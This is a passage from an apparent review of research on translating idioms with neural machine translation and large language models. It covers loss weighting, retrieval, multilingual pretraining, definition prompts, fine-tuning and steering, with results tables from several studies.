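Here ℓ_i is the model's usual penalty for sentence pair i, and A is the set of sentences with a listed phrase. The exponent is 1 for sentences in A and 0 for all others, so with an α of 5, a mistake on a sentence in A would count five times as much.

The other remedy, retrieval, gives the model access to its training data while it translates. For each token in the training translations, Liu and colleagues stored the model's hidden state and the word that came next. During translation, the model looks up the stored states closest to its current one, and combines the words that followed them with its own prediction:

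$$P(y)=\lambda\,P_{\text{retrieved}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{model}}(y)$$

Suppose the model gives "schopte" ("kicked") a probability of 0.6 and "stierf" ("died") 0.2, while the retrieved examples give them 0.1 and 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.35 for "schopte" and 0.5 for "stierf", so the idiomatic translation becomes the more likely one.

Liu and colleagues judged the translations themselves, giving 0 for a severe error in meaning, 0.5 for a major one and 1 otherwise. The table shows the average as a percentage, with the change in percentage points for each remedy. The unrelated sentences came from TED talks.

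| Test sentences | Without remedy | Extra weight | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, idioms | 61.8% | +8.3 | +4.8 | +12.9 |
| French, unrelated | 75.3% | −0.5 | +8.7 | +7.1 |
| Finnish, idioms | 48.0% | +8.0 | +7.6 | +13.9 |
| Finnish, unrelated | 76.5% | +1.2 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| Japanese, idioms | 41.5% | +4.9 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| Japanese, unrelated | 62.1% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −3.5 |

In French and Finnish, extra weight helped idioms and made little difference to other sentences. Retrieval looks more like a general improvement, since in French it helped unrelated sentences more than idioms. Many of the unrelated sentences that improved under the combined method contained names, including one where the original model had translated "Nigeria" as "Forbes".

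The Japanese model trained on only 1.6 million sentence pairs, compared with 33.8 million for French and 22.0 million for Finnish. This may explain why it gained less and got worse on unrelated sentences.

The combined method did not make the models translate too many phrases as idioms. On literal uses of the same phrases, scores rose by about four points in French and Finnish and fell by 0.4 in Japanese. The list doesn't distinguish the two uses, so literal sentences had also received extra weight in training. However, the French and Finnish tests contained only about 80 literal sentences each.

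With both remedies, 32% of the Finnish sentences with idioms still had a severe error, down from 43%. Translations of both common and rare idioms improved, but common ones remained easier, consistent with the frequency effect described earlier. Retrieval can't do much for a rare idiom if the training data hardly ever contains its translation.

In an earlier attempt to supply more examples, Rikters and Bojar extracted fixed phrases and their translations from the training data and added them as extra material. They report in *Paying Attention to Multi-Word Expressions in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that BLEU rose by 0.99 on sentences chosen because they contained such phrases, with no outstanding improvement on general text.

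### Learning from text in one language

Baziotis and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to translate idioms better without seeing more translations of them. They compared models trained from scratch with models that started from mBART, a network pretrained on separate texts in many languages.

To count mistakes, they developed the literal translation error rate, or LitTER. For each word of an idiom, a program looks up its translations in a bilingual dictionary, for example "schopte" for "kicked" and "emmer" for "bucket". It counts an error if the model's output contains any of these translations, but it ignores a word if the human translation contains one of that word's translations, because a literal rendering is acceptable there. The keyword method of Dankers and colleagues makes no such exception. But a model can also lower its LitTER by leaving the idiom out.

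For this reason, Baziotis and colleagues also aligned the idiom with the words that translate it, and measured how many of the model's words appeared in the human translation. These are the results for English–French, averaged so that each idiom counts equally:

| Translation examples of the test idioms | Literal errors, from scratch | Literal errors, pretrained | Matching words, from scratch | Matching words, pretrained |
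|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 48.4% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| 1,327 sentence pairs | 44.8% | 40.8% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| The same pairs, repeated 20 times | 37.1% | 28.9% | 32.3% | 32.9% |

Pretraining reduced literal errors by about eight percentage points even when the model had seen no translations of the test idioms. This is consistent with the suggestion that LLMs can learn an idiom's meaning from text in one language. However, pretraining also improved the models' translations in general, raising BLEU on news text from 34.8 to 38.6. The figures come from one training run per model, though Baziotis and colleagues report consistent results for Spanish.

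Translation examples helped too, although the 1,327 pairs made up only about 0.06% of the training data, so the 10% threshold in the artificial language is a poor guide to how many examples a real idiom needs. BLEU scores alone would have shown little of this improvement. For the model trained from scratch, adding the examples raised BLEU on the idiom sentences by only 0.9 points but reduced literal errors by 11.5 percentage points.

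The benefit of repeating the examples was less certain. In the pretrained model, literal errors fell from 40.8% to 28.9%, but the share of matching words hardly changed. The model may have replaced literal translations with other wrong ones, or with good paraphrases that differed from the human translation. The alignments were also often noisy or empty. Human judgements like those of Liu and colleagues would show which explanation is right.

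Baziotis and colleagues then looked inside the encoder for why pretraining helped. They replaced the hidden states of the idiom's words with states computed from the idiom alone, or from each word alone. The pretrained model's translations became clearly worse, while those of the model trained from scratch hardly changed. They call the model trained from scratch "myopic" because its states contain mostly information about the words themselves. An encoder that uses more context has a better chance of recognising an idiom, so this may be why pretraining helps. But Baziotis and colleagues had chosen pretraining before they ran this experiment, and narrowing the context also made the pretrained model less certain about ordinary words.

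### Could better composition make idioms worse?

Some researchers have tried to make translation more compositional. In 2023, Yin and colleagues trained models for consistency, which the tests with joined sentences measure. Joint dropout, a method from the same year, replaces matching phrases in the source and the translation with variables during training, so the model learns to translate the rest of the sentence the same way whatever the variable stands for.

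This could harm idiom translation. If a model learns to translate "kicked" the same way whatever follows, it may be more likely to use the literal "schopte" for "kicked the bucket". That harm isn't inevitable, because the English–Dutch models that trained on more data became more consistent and also translated fewer idioms literally. Measuring LitTER before and after either kind of training would show whether literal translations of idioms become more common.

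Another experiment by Baziotis and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. While training the pretrained model to translate, they replaced 10% of the words in either the source or the target with random ones. Voita and colleagues had found that random target words make a model rely more on the source, while random source words make it rely on the source less.

| Random words | Literal errors, no idiom examples | Literal errors, with idiom examples | Matching words, no idiom examples |
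|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 40.8% | 29.1% |
| In the target | 51.9% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| In the source | 36.5% | 36.4% | 26.0% |

Together, the two studies suggest that a model translates idioms more literally when it relies more on the source. They used different models, so the link is tentative. Making the model rely less on the source isn't a good remedy. With random source words, fewer of the idiom's translated words matched the human translation, and BLEU on news text fell from 38.6 to 36.2. Baziotis and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated more.

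### Telling the model what an idiom means

Researchers can put an idiom's meaning in an LLM's prompt. In *Translate Meanings, Not Just Words*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had large models define 3,990 English, 8,643 Chinese and 270 Japanese idioms, each in all three languages. Human raters gave the definitions an average of 2.92 out of 3. Li and colleagues then gave smaller models the relevant definition before asking for a translation.

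One of their examples contains a Chinese idiom for completing something in one go. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT left the idiom out of its translation. When the prompt included the definition, the model wrote "to make the discussion flow smoothly". When it had to define the idiom itself, it produced a garbled definition about success and translated the phrase as having "a successful discussion". In the example about chickens coming home to roost, GPT-4o mini had learned the meaning but did not use it. A database is more useful when the model hasn't learned the meaning at all.

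Li and colleagues report considerable improvements in idiom translation for three small models, based on GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 3. They checked these scores against human scores on small sets of sentences. The correlations were 0.69 for Chinese–English, 0.79 for English–Chinese and 0.67 for Japanese–English, compared with 0.25, 0.54 and 0.42 for a version of COMET.

The test was easier than ordinary translation because Li and colleagues told the model which idiom each sentence contained. A complete system would have to find the idiom and decide whether it was used figuratively.

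Developers can also train an LLM further on translated sentences. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (2024) examines whether this damages useful abilities, such as LLMs' less literal translation of idioms. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) measured the effect on idioms in LLaMA-65b, an older LLM. During one pass through human-quality translations, LitTER and a measure of correct idiom translation improved or stayed level, while COMET stopped improving early and sometimes fell. This training does not seem to have made this LLM translate idioms more literally.

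### Steering towards the figurative meaning

Steering changes a model's hidden states directly, so it's the most obvious way to apply what researchers have learnt about its internals. Adding the outputs of translation heads can make an LLM translate without an instruction to do so, but translating an idiom correctly requires a more precise change. Recent steering experiments with figurative language have covered understanding, rewriting or generating text, but not translation.

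*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) used steering to turn figurative sentences into literal ones. In "The city attacked the new policy", steering made the model replace the figurative use of "city" with a literal one, whereas without steering, models tended to rewrite the whole sentence. Steering from literal to figurative was harder, and stronger steering often added random noise. Amnesic probing had also only turned idiomatic translations into literal ones, but fixing overly literal translations of idioms requires the opposite change.

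*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tests whether a steering vector from one language can produce idioms, metaphors, irony or sarcasm in another. Each vector comes from up to 500 figurative examples and an equal number of literal image captions, so it may also contain other differences between captions and ordinary sentences. To steer translation, researchers could instead build the vector from figurative and literal uses of the same idiom, which MAGPIE already labels.

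Steering towards the figurative meaning could also cause errors. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how nine models interpret idioms and also tried steering on tests of idiom understanding. Without context, the models chose the figurative meaning 65.2% of the time on average. They identified figurative meanings correctly in 62.4% of cases but literal ones in only 45.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Steering every idiom towards its figurative meaning could therefore lower accuracy on literal meanings further, even if it corrected some idioms that had wrongly been translated literally.

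Particular attention heads may be better targets. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* identified heads that support the figurative interpretation, and Gomes found some that suppress it. Researchers could strengthen the supporting heads or switch off the suppressing ones while the model translates, then check its translations of both figurative and literal uses.
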